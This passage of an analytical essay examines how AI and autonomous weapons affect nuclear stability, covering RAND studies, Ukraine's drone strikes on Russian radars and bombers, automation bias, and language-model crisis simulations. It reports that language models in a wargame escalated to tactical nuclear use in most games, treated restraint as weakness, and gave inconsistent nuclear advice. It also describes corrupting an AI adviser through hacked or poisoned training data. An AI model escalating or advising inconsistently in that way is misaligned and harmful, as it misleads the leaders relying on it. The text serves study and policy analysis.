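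He is also sceptical that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent. A drone that follows a missile submarine has to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but it has little room for batteries and communicates poorly under water. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known narrow waters on their way to sea, would take a very large number of sensors. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts assume.

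RAND's model supports Horowitz, since it shows how hard the attack would be even if the attacker knew exactly where a launcher was. But Horowitz describes how the attacker would weigh a strike, while Geist and Lohn were worried about how the defender would see it. Even if American generals think a disarming strike is far too risky, Russian generals cannot be certain that they do.

Geist has since moved some way towards the sceptics. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. The same techniques that produce fake photographs of people can produce fake signals of missile launchers. A military can use its detailed knowledge of its own forces to design convincing decoys, while its opponent has to learn from incomplete data that may already contain fakes. Geist and Blumenthal called such deception systems "fog of war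 machines". Karadeniz (2025), in a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes them as combining methods such as deepfakes, false signals and radar deception.

The book also gives theoretical reasons for doubting that enough sensors will reveal everything. Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that analysts have to decide which reports to distrust, and that more reports of uncertain quality cannot settle that for them. The computing required can also grow faster than the available computing power as data accumulate, so an answer might arrive long after the launchers had moved. Lin acknowledges that this computing argument applies only to the worst cases, which may be rare in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. He is more persuaded by the argument that any nuclear power would take countermeasures as its forces became easier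 to find. When radar exposed bombers, air forces responded with jamming, low flying and chaff, strips of material that produce false radar echoes.

Perry World House contrasts Geist's view with the fear that an AI breakthrough could let one great power disarm another. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a later RAND report that Geist co-wrote, turns his view into advice, recommending that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception. It also recommends looking for ways to use AI to achieve mass, meaning large numbers of weapons. Mass is one of the qualities of swarms that Laird expected to alarm Moscow.

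Geist and Blumenthal predicted that better deception would create "a more jittery world", in which states could no longer judge the military balance or be sure that an opponent's openness was genuine. Deception also protects some targets better than others. A mobile launcher can hide in a forest among decoys, but an early-warning radar is a large, fixed building that transmits powerful signals. Geist's later work therefore answers the danger he described with Lohn in 2018 well, but answers Laird only in part. Russia could lose several radars and still retaliate if its launchers and submarines stayed hidden and orders reached their crews.

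### What Russia built

Laird's forecast that Russia would favour nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, has held up well. Russia first fired its Kinzhal missile at Ukraine in March 2022, though Laird had expected a regiment to deploy it only by 2024. The Russian navy sent a frigate to sea with Tsirkon missiles in January 2023, and in November 2024 Russia attacked Dnipro in Ukraine with a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik. In 2023 President Putin announced the transfer of nuclear weapons to Belarus, and in 2024 he broadened Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons.

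Laird's doubt that Russia would compete in autonomous weapons now looks mistaken. Russia has built attack drones in enormous numbers and by 2025 was launching hundreds at Ukraine in a single night. Some have software that can steer them to a target after the radio link fails. Russia's weak economy did not prevent this, because the government raised military spending sharply after invading Ukraine. Laird may still be right that Russia seldom copies American weapons, since it was responding to the needs of that war and took the design of its main long-range drone from Iran.

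Laird also drew too sharp a line between nuclear weapons and autonomy. He argued that Russia preferred nuclear weapons, citing the nuclear "superweapons" that Putin presented in 2018. But one of these, a nuclear-powered underwater drone now called Poseidon, would have to navigate across an ocean by itself because radio hardly works under water. Geist and Lohn described it as an application of AI and a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences. Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it, but Horowitz notes that people still dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment.

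Russia's investment in the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile, also makes Laird's main worry more serious. Geist and Lohn observed that Moscow had lost some confidence in its mobile launchers and was investing in large silo-based missiles again. A missile in a fixed silo would probably not survive a first strike, so Russia would have to launch it while the attack was still under way. That requires reliable warning, which makes an attack on Russia's radars more threatening.

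### Ukraine's attacks on radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two early-warning stations deep inside Russia. Satellite images showed damage to a Voronezh radar at Armavir, in the south. The results of the second attack, a few days later near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, were less certain. The argument that followed resembled the one Laird had imagined. American officials worried that the attacks could unsettle Moscow and said the stations had not supported Russia's war, while a Ukrainian official said Russia used them to watch Ukrainian missiles and drones.

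On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers at several air bases, including Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the Arctic. It launched 117 small drones from close to the bases, having smuggled them into Russia in wooden cabins on lorries. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and which Russia had been using to fire conventional ones at Ukrainian cities.

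The raid fits the last result of RAND's launcher model. Small conventional weapons launched from a few minutes away were enough, and the bombers were easier targets than mobile launchers because they stood in the open. The raid also exposes a weakness in Geist and Lohn's proposal for verifiable agreements to keep threatening weapons a certain distance from the launchers. Inspectors can count missile batteries near a border but would struggle to find drones in the back of a lorry.

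Neither operation was a real test of autonomous weapons. The long-range drones flew to fixed sites that people had chosen in advance. In the bomber raid, people also selected the targets, and operators steered the drones using Russian mobile phone networks. The security service said that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and followed a planned route.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack, although its published doctrine would have given it a pretext. The version Putin signed on 2 June 2020, the day Laird's essay appeared, included among its conditions for nuclear use an attack on critical sites whose damage would undermine a nuclear response. The 2024 revision added that Russia would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack. The day after the bomber raid, Russian negotiators met the Ukrainians in Istanbul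 as planned. Later that week Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine, all conventional.

This is evidence against any claim that strikes on nuclear-related targets lead quickly to nuclear use, but it is weaker evidence against Laird, who wrote about the United States. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up the raids and no defence against a Russian nuclear strike. It damaged only a small part of Russia's nuclear force and left the silos, mobile launchers and submarines untouched, so Moscow could be confident that it was not facing a disarming attack. War on the Rocks' *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, which summarises a study of more than 700 Russian military articles, describes a strategy that combines conventional and nuclear weapons, so a conventional reply to a limited attack is not surprising. If American swarms were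 destroying radars and command posts around Kaliningrad, Russian leaders would also have to consider the United States' thousands of nuclear warheads.

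## Machines that read signals and advise leaders

In a war, governments communicate partly through what their forces do. A lull in the bombing can be an offer to talk, and a visible alert can be a warning to go no further. Laird's fourth argument is that autonomous weapons would handle such signals badly. Unlike his two arguments about speed, it would hold even if leaders had enough time for diplomacy.

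### A lull in the fighting

Laird imagined a war in which autonomous weapons are widespread. One side scales back its attacks to show restraint or make room for negotiations. The other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, respond to the lull by attacking harder. Such weapons could also mistake a show of resolve for preparations for an imminent attack. Laird acknowledged that people already misread each other's signals, and claimed only that machines would probably make the problem worse.

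The argument depends on a condition Laird mentioned almost in passing, that people have "willingly or unwillingly" ceded decisions to machines. By his definition, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but that doesn't mean it decides how to answer a pause. Officers still choose when to launch it, which area it may search, what it may attack and for how long.

Suppose NATO sends a swarm to hunt air defences around Kaliningrad for two hours. After 40 minutes, Russia switches off its radars as a gesture of restraint, but the swarm carries on and destroys missile launchers that the radars no longer protect. Laird is right about the remaining 80 minutes, especially if jamming keeps a recall order from getting through. After that, NATO's commanders decide whether to send another swarm. But the attacks in those 80 minutes could do lasting harm, because Moscow might conclude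 that NATO had rejected its gesture and make no more. The danger is greater with weapons that stay in the air for days or that nobody can recall.

A human pilot might also attack the launchers. Radar crews switch off their radars to hide from missiles that home in on the signals, so a silent radar is ambiguous to a person as well as a machine. But someone can explain to the pilot over the radio that talks have begun.

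Engineers could also program a swarm to stop attacking when the enemy stops firing. But an enemy that knew the rule could stop firing whenever it needed to reload, so commanders would have a good military reason to reject the rule. This is another example of George's conflict between military logic and crisis management, and it makes Laird's assumption about programming plausible but not certain.

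Laird's worry about shows of resolve applies less well to weapons, because a weapon that recognises radars and vehicles does not need to work out what the enemy's government intends. Intelligence analysts, political leaders and the software that helps them have to judge whether an alert is a warning or the start of an attack. RAND's nine authors were considering that wider problem when they doubted that machines would understand signals as well as people do. Laird's essay does not analyse AI in nuclear decision-making, which other researchers have studied much more closely.

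### AI as an adviser

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), which SIPRI published in the same month as Laird's essay, was a much broader study. It looked at the modernisation plans of the nuclear-armed states, while Laird looked only at the United States and Russia. It considered positive as well as negative effects of AI, and its use in nuclear weapons and related systems as well as in conventional forces. SIPRI and Laird agreed that governments should address the risks while the technology was still young, but SIPRI also recommended transparency and confidence-building measures. Petr Topychkanov, one of the researchers, warned against overestimating the danger, but also against underestimating "the risk of doing nothing".

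A September 2024 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh compared the promise of AI in nuclear weapons systems with the practical realities. A June 2025 paper by Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examined how military AI in general can affect the risk of nuclear escalation (SIPRI, 2025). The second paper is closer to Laird's concern, since the autonomous weapons he discusses carry no nuclear warheads.

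Geist and Lohn had described the nuclear side of the problem in 2018. They considered a decision support system, software that would advise leaders on whether to escalate but leave the final decision to them and have no connection to the launchers. They thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any person. Commanders would then probably value its advice at least as highly as that of human advisers, even though success in a game proves little about nuclear war. Some participants in their workshops doubted that people would ever let a computer influence such a decision, while others could imagine getting used to it. Opinions seemed to differ by age.

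An enemy could corrupt the adviser by hacking it, tampering with its training data, or behaving for a long time in ways that set a false precedent. Geist and Lohn gave the example of an attacker who discovers a pattern of launches and trajectories that the software classifies as safe, and then fires real missiles in that pattern. The greater danger with an adviser is that its owner will overrate it, whereas the main danger with AI that tracks missile launchers was that the enemy would overrate it.

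The workshop participants agreed that the risk is greatest right after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Later, engineers improve the system and users learn its limits. Geist and Lohn thought an AI adviser could eventually make fewer mistakes than people and so make nuclear war less likely.

They described several ways this could happen. Better warning systems would produce fewer false alarms. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret. Allies would then need less reassurance, and a country like the United States could manage with fewer nuclear weapons, which would reassure its rivals. They also raised the idea of "radical transparency", in which a state gives its adversary a copy of its own algorithm for advising on escalation. The adversary could then see which actions would provoke a response, and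 would be less likely to provoke one by mistake.

The same knowledge would let an aggressor go right up to the threshold without crossing it. Geist and Lohn recognised this, and said the hopeful case for better intelligence depended on rivals having equally good systems, peaceful intentions and well-founded confidence in the systems' output. Those conditions are easiest to meet when the risk of war is already low.

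### Petrov and automation bias

The best-known case of a person overruling a warning system happened in September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The system gave the alert its highest confidence rating. Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He had a "funny feeling" about it and correctly reported to his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

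*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) uses Petrov's case to explain automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Petrov resisted this bias, but the system made that harder by displaying an interpretation of the flashes of light its satellites had detected. If the screen had displayed "flash" instead, Petrov would have had to interpret the signal himself, which would have taken some time.

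An alarm from an accurate warning system can still be a poor guide when attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, an alarm is about a hundred times more likely to be false than real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 90 per cent likely to be real. Nobody knows the true chance, so an officer's reading of the alarm depends heavily on how likely the officer already thought an attack was.

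A second Soviet program, VRYAN, made such fears worse. The KGB built it to compare American and Soviet strength and to warn leaders when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to report what matched their leaders' suspicions, and the program turned these reports into figures that seemed objective, which strengthened those suspicions. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, this feedback loop contributed to Soviet fears during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in late 1983 that Moscow allegedly took for possible cover for an attack. This resembles Laird's second case, in which a display of readiness is mistaken for the start of a war, but people made the mistake with a computer's help.

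Keeping a person in charge does not remove the bias. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they trusted their radar systems' incorrect identifications. Horowitz also cites flight-simulator research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed problems it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and reliable instruments contradicted it.

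By 2019, Horowitz and colleagues had suggested that Chinese officials might also trust their computers too much, partly because Chinese military writers believe in winning through scientific planning. Their source was Laird's *War Control*. In his 2020 essay, Laird himself did not link his findings to trust in computers.

Automation can also give people more time to decide. The Soviet Perimeter system, which some former officers say never entered service, was meant to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the military leadership could still communicate. If the leadership could not, the system would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. Soviet leaders did not tell the Americans about the system, although it could deter them only if they knew about it. Former officers said its purpose was to calm the Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning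 knowing that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. The risk was that, after a malfunction, a few officers could start a nuclear war.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

The most detailed recent test of how AI handles signals in a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

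Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model was informed that it was an accident.

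At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

One game comes close to Laird's fear about restraint. Claude was far ahead with one turn left before a deadline. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that its opponent's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 consistently signalled restraint and kept its word. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of these games.

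The games give much less support to Laird's other fear, that machines would mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. Near the deadlines, Claude and Gemini made the opposite mistake and dismissed real preparations as bluff. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as plans for a first strike, and chose to de-escalate. In another, it recognised a similar spiral but still launched a large nuclear campaign.

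Payne acknowledged that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three. The scoring is a more serious problem for anyone using the games to test Laird's argument. Each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game, so a player that paused while its opponent pressed on automatically lost ground. This rule is much like the one Laird imagined built into his weapons. The games therefore show what such a rule can produce, but give no reason to think that real forces would follow it. There were also no human players for comparison, and people too take restraint for weakness. Finally, the models played national leaders with the authority to stop the war, which Laird's weapons would not have as they flew over a battlefield.

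A much larger experiment found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

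The two sets of figures measure different things, since a single strike in a long game is enough to include that game in Payne's 95 per cent. But GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the design clearly matters. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision, with no opponent to beat or territory to win, so their experiment also cannot show how a model responds when an enemy pauses.

The experiment's most worrying finding about AI advisers is that their answers were inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear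 policy, and the experiment had no human answers for comparison. Even so, a leader who asked such a system only once would have no way of knowing whether it would give different advice if asked again.

### Who trusts the machine, and when

Horowitz offers a way to reconcile the hopeful and fearful views of AI advisers. In his three-stage model, people first expect too much of a new technology and are prone to automation bias. Accidents and disappointments then create a trust gap, in which the technology is better than people believe. With experience, people reach calibration, when their expectations match the technology's performance.

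Overconfident officers may believe a false alarm, while officers in the trust gap may ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz's historical example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. He adds that a little distrust may be useful in nuclear warning because it encourages people to check.

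His first stage matches Geist and Lohn's view that the risk is highest just after a capability arrives. The last stage is less plausible for nuclear war. Pilots can learn an autopilot's faults over thousands of flights, but nobody has data on nuclear attacks, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that good performance in peacetime may give leaders a false sense of security. Developers also replace language models so quickly that officers may still be learning one model's faults when the next arrives. Horowitz recommends training, and he and Lauren Kahn have found that people who know a little about AI are especially likely to be overconfident about it.

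Horowitz also theorizes that states confident in their second-strike capability have less to gain from automating nuclear decisions, while states that fear losing their arsenals may accept less reliable systems in return for speed. An American general said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber because it would carry nuclear weapons, while a Russian general suggested in 2012 that Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would also be relatively tempted. These are only a few examples, and he says the question remains open.

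If the theory is right, it connects Laird's third argument to AI in nuclear command. American swarms that appear to threaten Russia's radars and command posts would make Moscow less sure that it could retaliate, and so more willing to automate its warning systems. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* reports a similar pressure in China, where officials worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false alarm. Making a warning system more sensitive so that it misses fewer attacks also makes false alarms more likely.

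Horowitz is optimistic mainly because militaries want their systems to work, and software with serious safety flaws does not work well. He adds that leaders dislike tying their own hands and that militaries want full control over their most destructive weapons. But Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, quoted in *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), suggest that the United States may need an automated system for responding to a nuclear attack. Payne summarises Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments as evidence that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. If so, a weak state might choose automation because it ties its leaders' hands.

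### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States jointly committed to this in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz counts China and the other three countries as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised human control "in some form", adding Russia, India and Pakistan but not Israel or North Korea.

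These promises of human control are political statements that no treaty enforces. Checking whether states keep them would be at least as hard as checking how autonomous a vehicle is. The promises are also narrower than they sound. The Patriot crews in Iraq had human control, and Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker. A president who orders a launch on a faulty program's advice would also be keeping the promise. Because the promises cover only nuclear weapons, they don't limit a conventional swarm that keeps attacking through a lull.
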